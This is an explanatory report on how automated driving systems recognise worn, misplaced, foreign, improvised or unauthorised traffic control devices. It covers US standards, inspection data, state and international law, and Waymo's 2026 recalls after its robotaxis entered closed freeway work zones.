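# How automated vehicles recognise and respond to nonstandard cones, barricades and signs

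## What are traffic control devices, and how do real ones depart from the standard?

Traffic control devices are the signs, signals, road markings, cones, barricades and similar objects used to tell road users what to do or expect. Many are permanent, but road crews, police officers and firefighters put out temporary ones when roadworks, a crash or a flood has changed the normal rules or layout of a road. Traffic engineers call the affected stretch a temporary traffic control zone. National authorities publish manuals on how the devices should look and where they should go. On real roads, many are faded, in the wrong place, peculiar to the area, or improvised, such as a kitchen chair placed over a pothole.

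Human drivers mostly cope with this without much thought. An automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated limits with nobody supervising from the driver's seat, must cope too. It can drive into a closed lane or road (a missed closure), or stop or turn away when the road is open (a false closure). A system tuned strongly to avoid one of these errors will tend to make more of the other, and devices that depart from the manual make both more likely.

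### The devices and their standard

In the United States the standard is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, or MUTCD, whose 11th edition dates from December 2023. Part 6, the Federal Highway Administration's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), covers road works and incident scenes. The agency defines a traffic control device as a sign, signal, marking or other object that uses colour, shape, symbols, words, sound or touch, and whose primary purpose is to give road users a regulatory, warning or guidance message. A concrete barrier's primary purpose is to stop vehicles, so it counts as a device only when a crew sets it where a line of cones would go and adds markings to guide traffic. Floodlights and crash cushions are not devices, although a camera will see many of them around road works.

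The manual's rules also differ in force. A "standard" uses "shall", "guidance" uses "should", an "option" uses "may", and "support" gives background information. So a metal drum breaks a requirement, while cones set too far apart only go against a recommendation.

Cones must be predominantly orange and made of a material that will not damage a car that hits them. They must be at least 18 inches (46 cm) tall on slow roads by day, and at least 28 inches (71 cm) on freeways and other fast highways, and on any highway at night. Cones used at night also need either a light or white retroreflective bands, which send headlamp light back towards its source. Drums are at least 36 inches high and 18 inches wide, with horizontal orange and white stripes, the top one orange. They are light and deformable, but the Federal Highway Administration notes that drivers respect them because they look like formidable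 obstacles. Narrow tubes and striped vertical panels serve the same purpose where space is limited.

A barricade has one to three striped rails on a frame. Types 1 and 2 are for places where traffic keeps moving past. Type 3, which has three rails at least 4 feet long, is for closing all or part of a road. The stripes slope down at 45 degrees towards the side on which traffic should pass, so a barricade striped for one side of the road points the wrong way on the other. Any of these objects is a channelising device when a crew uses several in a row to guide traffic along a path.

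Temporary warning signs normally have black lettering on an orange background, though responders at a crash may use a fluorescent pink background instead. Regulatory signs such as STOP and ROAD CLOSED keep their ordinary design. A crew must not put up ROAD CLOSED where traffic still gets through on fewer lanes, or where the actual closure is some distance beyond the sign.

An arrow board is a black panel with a grid of yellow lamps, usually on a trailer or truck. A flashing arrow means that a lane is closing and traffic must merge to one side. The board also has a caution mode, which flashes lamps in the corners, in a bar or in alternating diamonds, and doesn't direct drivers to change lanes. This is the only mode that crews may use for work on the shoulder. Crews also may not use the arrow for a lane shift, where every lane continues but bends sideways. In flashing mode, the lamps need to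 be lit for only half of each cycle, so a single camera frame can easily show a working board with no lamps lit.

### One ordinary lane closure

The Federal Highway Administration publishes several dozen work zone drawings, called "typical applications". One covers a week-long closure of a freeway's right-hand lane, for which the agency divides the zone into four areas.

A driver first meets the advance warning area. ROAD WORK AHEAD comes almost a mile before the lane begins to close. Half a mile later there is a RIGHT LANE CLOSED sign, and 1,500 feet after that a symbol of a lane ending. Another 1,000 feet on, the drums begin. (These are recommended minimum distances for freeways. On a slow city street the signs may be 100 feet apart, and a single one may do.)

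The drums mark the transition area, where the crew moves traffic out of its normal path with a taper. A taper is a slanted row of channelising devices, or sometimes painted markings, that gradually closes the lane. Because traffic here has to merge into an occupied lane, this taper must be longer than one that only shifts traffic sideways, and the required length increases with speed. An arrow board should stand on the shoulder where the taper starts, and on a freeway each closed lane must have one. If the paved shoulder is at least 8 feet wide, a shorter taper should close it before traffic reaches this one.

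The activity area comes next. It contains the work space, the open lane beside it and an optional empty buffer where a stray vehicle might recover before reaching the workers. Traffic then returns to its usual lanes in the termination area. The drawing shows an optional END ROAD WORK sign 500 feet beyond the work. Without that sign, the zone ends at the last device, and drivers have to infer that the restrictions are over because there are no more drums.

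For a job of more than three days, the contractor should remove painted lane lines that no longer apply. For a shorter job, the old lines usually stay, running straight into the closed lane, and the crew should add devices that emphasise the right path. On a one-day job, the drums therefore conflict with the painted lines by design, and traffic should follow the drums.

### Five ways to depart from the standard

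An off-standard device departs from the applicable manual in design, condition or placement. These departures fall into five kinds, and a single device can show several at once.

Many devices are worn or dirty. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Quality Standards for Temporary Traffic Control Devices* (2024) lists asphalt splatter, cement slurry, punctures, dents, torn reflective bands and faded orange as ordinary results of roadwork. Errant vehicles cause much of the damage, according to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Quality Standards* (2021), but devices also deteriorate in storage, in shipment and each time a crew sets them up, moves them or takes them down. A drum that has lost most of its reflective sheeting may look acceptable in daylight but be nearly invisible at night.

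Others are misplaced, missing or left behind. Wind and passing trucks knock cones over or push them out of line. Crews can leave a ROAD WORK AHEAD sign standing after the work ends, although the manual requires them to remove devices as soon as practical once they are no longer needed, and to cover or remove them during short breaks in the work. The Montana Department of Transportation's *Temporary Traffic Control Device Quality Guidance* says, among other things, that a device should fulfil a need and command respect. Even in perfect condition, a leftover sign fulfils no need, and drivers who pass enough of them will presumably stop respecting other signs.

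A third group has a local or foreign design. Designs differ even within one country. The national manual lets crews use an arrow that lights up in sequence, and Ohio's quality scale covers that mode, but Wisconsin treats arrow boards that use it as unacceptable. Wisconsin also requires fluorescent orange sheeting on signs and drums, whereas the national manual makes it optional. Agencies may also write their own sign messages if no standard one fits. Foreign designs differ more. A British road-works warning, for example, is a red-bordered triangle rather than an orange diamond. A device in this group may comply fully with local rules but still depart from the manual that a driver, or the developer of a driving system, learned first.

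Improvised devices are made from things not built for the purpose, such as a chair placed over a pothole, a branch stuck in a broken drain cover, or a board with ROAD OUT painted on it by hand. The boundary between improvised and standard devices is not always sharp. A barricade that a contractor builds from bare planks is easy to recognise, but it fails Ohio's standard, which counts unpainted wooden rails as a reason to reject a barricade. The manual allows channelising devices that it does not describe, but only in special situations and on the basis of an engineering study, and they should still match the usual size, colour and stripes.

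Finally, people place devices without authority, though the devices themselves may be flawless. The Federal Highway Administration makes temporary traffic control the responsibility of the public body or site owner with jurisdiction over the road, and regulatory signs need that body's authorisation. A resident who saves a parking space with a cone and a student who drags a barricade across a street as a joke both lack this authority.

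A device's appearance therefore doesn't always show whether it has official authority. The prankster's barricade looks right but has none, while a firefighter who is entitled to close a lane may block it with a ladder, which appears in no manual. Whether a driver must legally obey either is a separate question. The ladder is probably the harder case for a machine that has learned mainly what devices look like, because missing it could mean driving into an emergency scene.

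### Why departures are normal

Some of the variety is deliberate rather than careless. The Federal Highway Administration says that "no one set of TTC [temporary traffic control] devices can satisfy all conditions" and that it would be impractical to define details for every application. Planners should alter the typical drawings to fit the site. They may lengthen tapers and sign spacings, and may leave out any device that a drawing labels optional. On a quiet, slow road, a few signs, one flagger or the flashing lights on a maintenance truck could be adequate.

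The duration of the work has a similar effect. The manual has five categories, from long-term (more than three days in one place) down to short-duration (up to an hour) and mobile (moving along the road). Putting out and collecting the full set of devices often takes longer than a very short job itself, and workers are exposed to traffic throughout. Crews may therefore use a simplified set-up, perhaps with strong flashing lights on the truck to make up for the missing cones. A vehicle that recognises a lane closure only after seeing the full sequence of signs will miss closures that are properly set up.

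The rules are looser still in emergencies. In the first response to an incident, responders may use traffic control devices "on hand", provided that these do not create unnecessary additional hazards. Read literally, this covers proper devices already in the vehicle, such as four cones and a box of flares, but not other objects within reach. Even so, the first people at a crash can lawfully mark it with far less than the drawings show. If they start with flares or light sticks, they should add channelising devices as soon as practical. They should move to the full procedures if they expect the incident to last more than 24 hours. For a minor incident of under half an hour, the Federal Highway Administration accepts that a lane closure with devices is generally not possible or practical. Emergency lights will often be the main cue, and the agency regards them as a warning only, not as effective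 traffic control.

### How common are they?

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Maintenance of temporary traffic control devices* requires each American highway agency to have guidelines on the condition of its devices and to inspect them often enough to uphold those guidelines. This requirement is part of a set of rules from 2007, which the Federal Highway Administration has since revised, as it explains in *Temporary Traffic Control Devices Final Rule*, a set of questions and answers updated in April 2026. A state can write its own guidelines or borrow them, for instance from the photographs in *Quality Guidelines*, a pocket handbook from the American Traffic Safety Services Association.

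The handbook and the states of Ohio, Wisconsin and Montana all use the same three grades: acceptable, marginal and unacceptable. Ohio's version shows how these work. When a crew first sets up a zone, and again at each major change of stage, every device must be acceptable. After that, up to a quarter of each type may slip to marginal through wear and damage. An unacceptable device has to go within 12 hours of notification. The dividing lines are quite specific:

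- A sign becomes unacceptable once any letter has lost more than half of its painted strokes.
- An arrow board may have two dead lamps, but none in the head of the arrow.
- Drums with numerous tears and scratches in their bands are marginal so long as no large area of sheeting is missing.
- A row of channelising devices with one missing is marginal too.

The Wisconsin Department of Transportation is even more lenient for jobs under 12 hours. A quarter of the cones and barricades may be marginal at the start, and that share may rise during the day.

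In a closure with 80 drums, 20 can be visibly tattered and the contractor is still within Ohio's rules. An unacceptable drum can stand for a whole night after somebody has reported it. Because the scales allow some devices to be in poor condition at any time, a driving system has to be able to recognise poor devices too.

Actual counts are scarcer. The best available are in the Maryland State Highway Administration's *Work Zone Traffic Control Inspection Ratings Report* (2024). The agency's staff, mostly inspectors from its seven districts, made about 6,749 inspections during the year and scored each work zone from 0 to 4. A score of 2.5 or more means that the zone meets the state standard (grade B) or exceeds it (grade A). Scores from 2.0 to 2.49 are below standard (C), and a zero denotes a fatal flaw (F). The average was a B. Adding up the district tables gives the numbers of zones that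 fell short:

| Type of work | Inspections | Graded C or F | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2,894 | 45 | 1.6% |
| Utilities | 1,913 | 126 | 6.6% |
| Maintenance | 946 | 22 | 2.3% |
| Bridges | 551 | 4 | 0.7% |
| All other | 445 | 37 | 8.3% |
| Total | 6,749 | 234 | 3.5% |

On these figures, about one zone in 29 (3.5%) was below standard. But each grade covers a whole zone, and a zone graded B can contain many drums in poor condition, so the share of off-standard devices is probably much higher. Inspectors most often report dirty or damaged signs, wrong messages, contradictory signs left uncovered, missing arrow boards, bad spacing and incorrect tapers. They also mention mowers working without lights and travelling against the traffic.

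The grading looks uneven, too. In District 4, 855 of 864 zones got a B and none got an A. District 6 made almost the same number of inspections and gave 23 As, 67 Cs and 22 of the state's 28 Fs. The work in District 6 may be that much more variable, but it seems at least as likely that some inspectors give a B to anything without an obvious defect.

The gap between utilities and construction is harder to dismiss because it fits earlier research. *Utility Work Zone Safety Guidelines and Training* (2007), a review by Wayne State University and Bradley University for the federal government, reports that most work by gas, electricity, telephone and cable companies is short and takes place in daytime on local roads. A detailed plan for each site is often impractical, and the signs that mark the start and end of an ordinary work zone may be absent. The research behind the MUTCD had rarely examined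 utility work.

Agencies also disagreed on what a short job was. The two universities cite a survey of 17 state transportation agencies in which "short duration" ranged from under 15 minutes in Oregon to 12 hours in Maryland, compared with one hour in the national manual. They also describe fieldwork in Michigan, where the same type of job took quite different times at different places. A crew that sets out devices for a 30-minute job and is still there after 90 minutes will not stop to upgrade them. A companion gap study, also titled *Utility Work Zone Safety Guidelines and Training*, adds that utility companies and contractors interpret the MUTCD differently, which produces non-uniform set-ups. This evidence is nearly 20 years old, and practice may have improved. However, the manual's duration categories have not changed, and Maryland's utility zones in 2024 still fell short about four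 times as often as its construction zones.

These records leave out a lot. Maryland's inspectors looked at state-maintained highways, not city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving. The quality scales in Ohio and Wisconsin explicitly exclude emergencies. An inspection of active work is unlikely to include a sign that a crew forgot last month, and will never include the resident's parking cone. Most importantly, inspectors grade standard devices such as drums, but none of these sources counts improvised ones such as chairs. Highway agencies therefore cannot tell a developer how often a vehicle will meet an improvised device, and an estimate would have to come from the logs of vehicles that drive the streets every day.

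### The parts of an automated driving system

How such a vehicle responds to the chair depends on several parts of its system. It usually has cameras and radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras capture colour and lettering, while lidar and radar are better at detecting solid objects and measuring how far away they are.

Perception is the software that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene, which might include a cone, a pedestrian and an unknown object 40 metres ahead. Many systems compare this description with a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals. The map normally shows the road as it was before the work crew arrived.

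The planner uses the description and the map to choose a path and speed. It has to decide whether the chair is rubbish to steer round or a marker that the lane is closed.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A developer can exclude known road works from it, but not unannounced closures.

If the vehicle still cannot determine how to proceed, it may call on remote assistance. Remote staff view its camera feeds and answer its questions or suggest a path, but they do not steer it directly.

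## What does the law require when a device is defective or improvised?

The MUTCD binds the people who put devices out, while a driver's duties come from state law. The Federal Highway Administration recommends that states have statutes that are adequate for enforcing temporary controls and flexible enough for conditions that change as the work goes on. Many states have the same three rules in nearly the same words because their legislators borrowed from a model law, the Uniform Vehicle Code.

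### The duty, the defence and the presumption

Section 3111 of Pennsylvania's vehicle code, part of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Traffic-Control Devices*, requires drivers to obey any applicable official device "placed or held in accordance with" the code. "Held" covers a flagger's paddle. A uniformed police officer or an appropriately dressed person authorized to direct traffic can overrule the device. The fine for disobedience is $150.

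Under the same section, the state cannot enforce an offence that depends on an official device, such as running a stop sign, if the device was not in proper position or was not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person" at the time and place of the alleged violation. The driver's defence in either case is usually called the legibility defence.

Finally, if a device stands in roughly the position that the code requires, a court presumes that a lawful authority put it there, unless competent evidence shows otherwise. A court also presumes that a device that purports to meet the legal requirements does meet them. Without these presumptions, a prosecutor might have to find the worker who placed each sign. The presumptions also mean that small departures from the manual don't release anyone from the duty to obey, so a tattered drum that Ohio's inspectors would grade as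 marginal should still count.

Utah had all three rules in *Obeying devices* (2006), an older edition of its code. Oregon's statute, *Use of traffic control device placement or legibility as evidence* (2011), treats the legibility defence as a bar to conviction and refers to a "reasonably observant person". California's *Vehicle Code section 41101* contains the two presumptions but no legibility defence, so a Californian driver who could not read a sign would need an argument from outside that section.

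### Four devices, four answers

Suppose that a stop sign has faded to pale pink and its lettering has almost gone. Drivers still have a duty to obey it because a highway authority put it up, and the legibility defence depends on how much of the sign they can make out. Only stop signs are octagonal in the United States, so a driver who can see the shape knows what the sign means without reading the word, and a court could well decide that this makes it legible enough. At night, with no reflective sheeting left, the same sign might be invisible until the car is beside it. The test applies at the time and place of the alleged violation, so the sign can be enforceable during the day but not at night.

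If the defence succeeds, the driver avoids only the penalty for running the stop sign. Under section 3111, provisions that do not require a device still apply when there is none. In Pennsylvania, these include the rules on right of way at unsigned junctions, safe speed for the conditions and careless driving. A driver who crosses at full speed and hits a cyclist can be charged under those rules, and the cyclist can sue for negligence.

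If the wind blows a ROAD CLOSED sign flat on the verge, a driver who passes it has a good defence in Pennsylvania, because the sign is plainly out of position. The sign probably loses the presumption of authority too, since lying on the ground is not even approximately the position the code requires. But the bridge round the bend may still be missing. A driver who noticed the sign and carried on at the same speed would have a weak defence to a charge of careless driving, because the sign was still a warning even after it stopped being an enforceable order. It is also possible that the road reopened last week and the crew forgot the sign.

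The defence is meant to help a court decide afterwards whether punishing someone would be fair, not to guide driving. If a developer relied on it to let a vehicle ignore fallen signs, the vehicle would miss closures.

A chair that a resident puts over a pothole is legally an obstacle, not a traffic control device. Drivers have no duty to obey it, and there is no presumption in its favour, because the resident is not a highway authority and a chair doesn't resemble any device in the manual. A driver must avoid hitting the chair and should assume that somebody had a reason for putting it there, but may go round it when that is safe, so treating the whole street as closed would be a false closure.

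The answer is less clear if the resident uses a genuine cone, or if a student drags a barricade across the road. A device in a plausible place may attract the presumption, so that the court assumes an authority put it there unless the driver brings evidence that someone else did. The exact wording could matter, because Pennsylvania's presumption covers "official" devices, which leaves room to argue that a resident's cone never was one, while California's covers any "traffic sign or traffic control device". Drivers who ignore a plausible device take the risk that it was real, and a vehicle at the kerb cannot wait for evidence. Whether the vehicle could detect by technical means that the device is not official is a separate problem.

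A hand-lettered DETOUR board at a crash probably gets no presumption by itself. The manual lets responders begin with devices "on hand", but it also requires devices for incident management to comply with its provisions, and a word in marker pen on plywood most likely doesn't. If a police officer is waving traffic towards the board, the officer's direction is binding whatever the board looks like. In Pennsylvania, that direction outranks any device. In California, the Vehicle Code's *Lawful Orders And Inspections* (2007 edition) makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful order, signal or direction from a uniformed peace officer on duty.

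California Vehicle Code section 2818 makes it unlawful to cross a pattern of cones, flares or electronic beacons set up to regulate traffic, or one that is present while public safety personnel are controlling traffic or managing an emergency scene. The section sets no minimum cone height and does not require reflective bands, so undersized cones from a fire engine can close a lane even if the sign beside them has no legal force.

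If a passing motorist propped the board up before any responder arrived, nobody is obliged to follow it. But anyone who has read it knows there is trouble ahead and has to drive accordingly.

None of these statutes mentions improvised devices. The answers above apply general wording to objects that the legislators probably didn't have in mind, and a court could disagree with some of them, particularly the one about the resident's cone.

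### What could "ordinarily observant" mean for a machine?

Oregon's legibility defence dates from 1983, and its drafters had human eyesight in mind. An automated vehicle's roof camera may have a better view over traffic than a driver does, and its lidar can detect an unlit barricade on a dark road. But the same vehicle may fail to recognise a dirty sign that a person would identify at once from a few legible letters and the hole in the road behind it.

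Read literally, the test depends on whether an ordinarily observant person could have seen the sign, regardless of what the software can detect. If a person could have seen it, the software's failure to do so is no defence, just as looking at a phone is no defence for a driver. The same would apply to software that misread a flashing arrow board because its lamps were off in one frame, since a person watching for two seconds would see an arrow.

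The literal reading gives an odder result when the vehicle has information that a person would lack. If an overgrown hedge hides a stop sign that is recorded in the vehicle's stored map, the offence is unenforceable because no ordinarily observant person could see the sign. A negligence claim might still succeed, because courts normally consider what a defendant knew, and a company would struggle to justify crossing that junction at speed when its own map contained the sign.

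One could instead compare the vehicle with a competent machine. The advantage is that this would excuse failures no current sensor could avoid, but not a system's failure to detect what competing systems detect easily. However, road crews make and inspect signs for people. A highway agency could not know whether a worn sign was still enforceable against machines, and the answer could change with each software release. The human benchmark therefore seems better for deciding on a penalty, but it is too lenient for judging whether a vehicle is safe wherever the machine has better sensing or more information than a person would.

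Automation improves the evidence. When a human driver says that a sign was unreadable, the only evidence is often the driver's word and the officer's. An automated vehicle has recordings, which could show that mud covered the sign, or that the software detected it and the vehicle drove on anyway. These recordings need careful interpretation, because a camera's exposure and resolution differ from human vision, and a sign that looks black in a frame may have been readable from the driver's seat.

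### California's rules for automated vehicles

California has written the most specific rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced their adoption on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later that year.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial operation, requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances. The system may depart from them only where this is needed to make the vehicle's occupants or other people on the road safer. This brings in the ordinary law on devices, including the rule against crossing a pattern of cones, but adds nothing on defective or improvised ones. The manufacturer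 must also certify that it has a process for continually updating its maps as the physical environment changes, taking account of reliable public information where appropriate.

The safety exception could matter a good deal at improvised closures. Suppose the hand-lettered board sends traffic the wrong way along a one-way street to get around a crash. If no officer is directing traffic, a vehicle that follows the board breaks an ordinary rule, and the manufacturer would have to argue that this was necessary for safety. Waiting behind the crash would be easier to defend legally, even if the vehicle blocked an ambulance.

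A manufacturer must also list the conditions in which its vehicles cannot operate reliably and describe what the vehicles do when they encounter one. It could list road works, but for unannounced closures the description of the vehicle's response is arguably more important.

The DMV's rules for driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds come closer to addressing the problem. When conditions on an approved route call for a detour, the remote staff must follow directions from first responders, traffic control personnel "and/or devices". The word "official" does not appear before "devices", so the clause might cover the plywood board. But if the detour conflicts with legal limits on height, length or weight, the manufacturer must make sure that the truck can park legally while someone assesses whether it can take the route. The future of these truck rules is less certain than that of the rest, because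 a union sued the DMV in August 2026 over permits for driverless heavy trucks, as CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

Police needed a new procedure to enforce these rules. An ordinary Californian traffic citation goes on a person's driving licence, and a driverless car has no licensed driver, a DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, officers who observe an alleged violation have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand sensor data and camera footage.

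The section that creates the notice sets no fine. The notice matters because of what the DMV may do with the information. The officer must record the alleged violation, the time, the place, the number plate and confirmation that the automated system was driving. The officer does not have to record the sign's condition, so a notice for passing a fallen sign may look the same as one for passing an upright sign unless the officer adds that detail or the DMV asks for footage.

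Until 2026, California's DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, a briefing for a June hearing. In August 2023, after Cruise's robotaxis had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now order such a cut, limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

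The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It cited such a hazard when it barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in place meanwhile.

These powers depend on risk rather than guilt, so a legibility defence like Oregon's can prevent a conviction but not a permit restriction. A company whose vehicles repeatedly drove past fallen ROAD CLOSED signs might have a defence to every ticket and still lose permission to use those roads. That seems right, because the danger to a road crew is the same whether or not the sign was legally enforceable.

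The reporting rules are better at capturing cases where a vehicle wrongly treats a road as closed than cases where it misses a real closure. Companies must file quarterly reports of "immobilisations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a live lane, cannot continue and needs a human to drive or retrieve it. A car that stopped at the resident's chair would appear in these reports if someone had to come and move it. A car that drives through a line of cones does not appear in any routine report unless it crashes or an officer writes a notice. The DMV may ask a company about any credible report, including one from a member of the public, but this depends on someone noticing the error.

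### United Nations, European Union and British rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes their common safety requirements and shared method of validating vehicles. A system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it follows traffic rules.

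There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a notice from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation after formal notice, so this one cannot take effect before late December 2026. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which the United States helped to draft and which has no direct force. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country has to put such a text through its own national process, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt it.

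The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's main provision on perception, under which the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. This is broad enough to include a chair as well as a cone, but it doesn't specify the right response to either. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and then monitor its vehicles in service. Whether improvised devices get any attention will therefore depend largely on whether the manufacturer thinks of them and the authority asks about them.

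Guidance could fill part of the gap, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was still a draft in the spring, due for discussion in September. The draft regulation's paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic is the nearest thing in the UN rules to a limit on false closures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a May proposal to revise the guidance on that paragraph.

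The United States has no federal regulation of this kind in force, and Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace the various state rules with a clearer federal framework, but it had not become law when Sidley wrote in March.

The European Union has a type-approval regulation in force for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Under type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before a vehicle can be sold, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The manufacturer must document that the system is free from unreasonable safety risks in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its lifetime. Traffic rules and temporary signs still differ between member states. An early draft of the annexes by the European Commission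 (2021) would have required manufacturers to list the countries and areas where an assessment had found that the system complied with local traffic rules. Under that approach, an assessment based only on German road works would not automatically have covered Portuguese ones.

Britain endorsed the UN rules, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Its law for human drivers resembles the American model in that, under the Road Traffic Act 1988, courts presume a traffic sign is of the correct type and lawfully placed unless someone proves otherwise. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation depend on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and it counts driving as legal if the risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. A test based on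 infractions will cover a police officer's cones more easily than a chair, because ignoring a chair is not an infraction.

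## What has gone wrong on real roads?

The fullest public account of automated vehicles driving into closed roads is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Within a year, it had stopped those rides twice because its cars kept entering road works.

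Most of the detail comes from safety recalls. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. Waymo owns all its cars, so it fixes software defects by installing an update. The manufacturer writes the report, so the chronology is the company's own account rather than an investigator's finding.

### Thirteen entries in the spring of 2026

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway road works. Waymo cars did the same five more times on April 19. Waymo describes the construction zones as "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so in principle it could have routed its cars around them even if the cars couldn't read the signs.

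Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures. The filing doesn't describe these mitigations.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way by driving between the cones that closed the adjacent lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

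Elliot Slade, a passenger on a San Francisco ride that month, told CBS News that the car sped up after construction signs, lights and police appeared in the distance. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. This is a frightened passenger's recollection, and CBS News does not say whether the ride was on May 18. But it fits the defect Waymo reported, that a car might enter a freeway construction zone and "drive at speed" there.

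Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. None of the 13 entries into work zones led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. The most natural explanation seems to be that the cars on each day met the same closure, though Waymo has not disclosed whether they did. Cars with the same software that approach the same cones in similar light are likely to repeat each other's mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a closure that the previous driver misread.

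### Missing a closure, or giving it too little weight

Waymo attributed the defect to the cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

Waymo attributes all six Phoenix entries to failures of recognition, which could cover several faults. The cameras may have missed the signs, or the software may have detected a sign but misread it. The software may also have read the words correctly but failed to connect them to the ramp the car was about to take.

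In a failure of priority, the system registers the closure, at least in part, but gives something else more weight. Suppose a car ahead brakes sharply while the next lane is empty because a road crew has closed it. A planner that compares the risks of possible paths could easily rate the empty lane as the safest, particularly if the workers are still several hundred metres away. This example is hypothetical, since Waymo has not said what the "other freeway hazards" were. The gaps between cones are often wide enough for a car, so a planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid hitting can find a path between them.

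A car can also detect every cone and still not recognise the construction zone. The seven Bay Area cars drove between cones, and Waymo reported no collisions, so at least some of them may have detected the cones as obstacles. If so, they did not recognise that the row of cones closed the lane, and better cone detection alone would not have helped.

The two faults need different repairs. Training on more pictures of closure signs might have kept the Phoenix cars off the ramps, but it would not fix a planner that detects a closure and drives in to avoid a braking car. Waymo wrote "and/or" between the two causes when it described the Bay Area entries, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven cars had each problem.

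### The June remedy

On June 17, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, still described the remedy as under development. The version of the recall report that NHTSA received that day promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". Waymo gave the details in an amended version on July 2:

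- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.
- In the same situation, it responds better to authorised emergency vehicles.
- Waymo changed its operations to identify pre-planned construction zones and make entry into them less likely.
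- Remote assistance can do more if a car enters a freeway construction zone anyway.

The changes to recognition and priority correspond to the two stated causes. Slowing down is a sensible addition because the car only has to detect a possible construction zone, and a lower speed limits the harm if the other changes fail. The operational change should help with scheduled closures like those in Phoenix, but it can do little about a lane that firefighters have just closed.

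Waymo published no test results with this list, so readers of the filing can't tell how much the company's efforts improved performance.

According to the filing, Waymo started updating the cars on June 16, "began to resume" freeway operations on June 25 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. The return to freeways therefore started before the last car was updated, although Waymo may have sent only updated cars. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the return only "in the summer". A report of a July restart would not necessarily conflict with the filing, because Waymo described a gradual return and its amended report is dated July 2. June 25 is the better-supported date for the first cars' return.

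### October and November 2026

Waymo's vehicles continued to enter closed lanes. The company's next filing on the subject, recall 26E086, lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

California's DMV singled out two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesman giving these dates.

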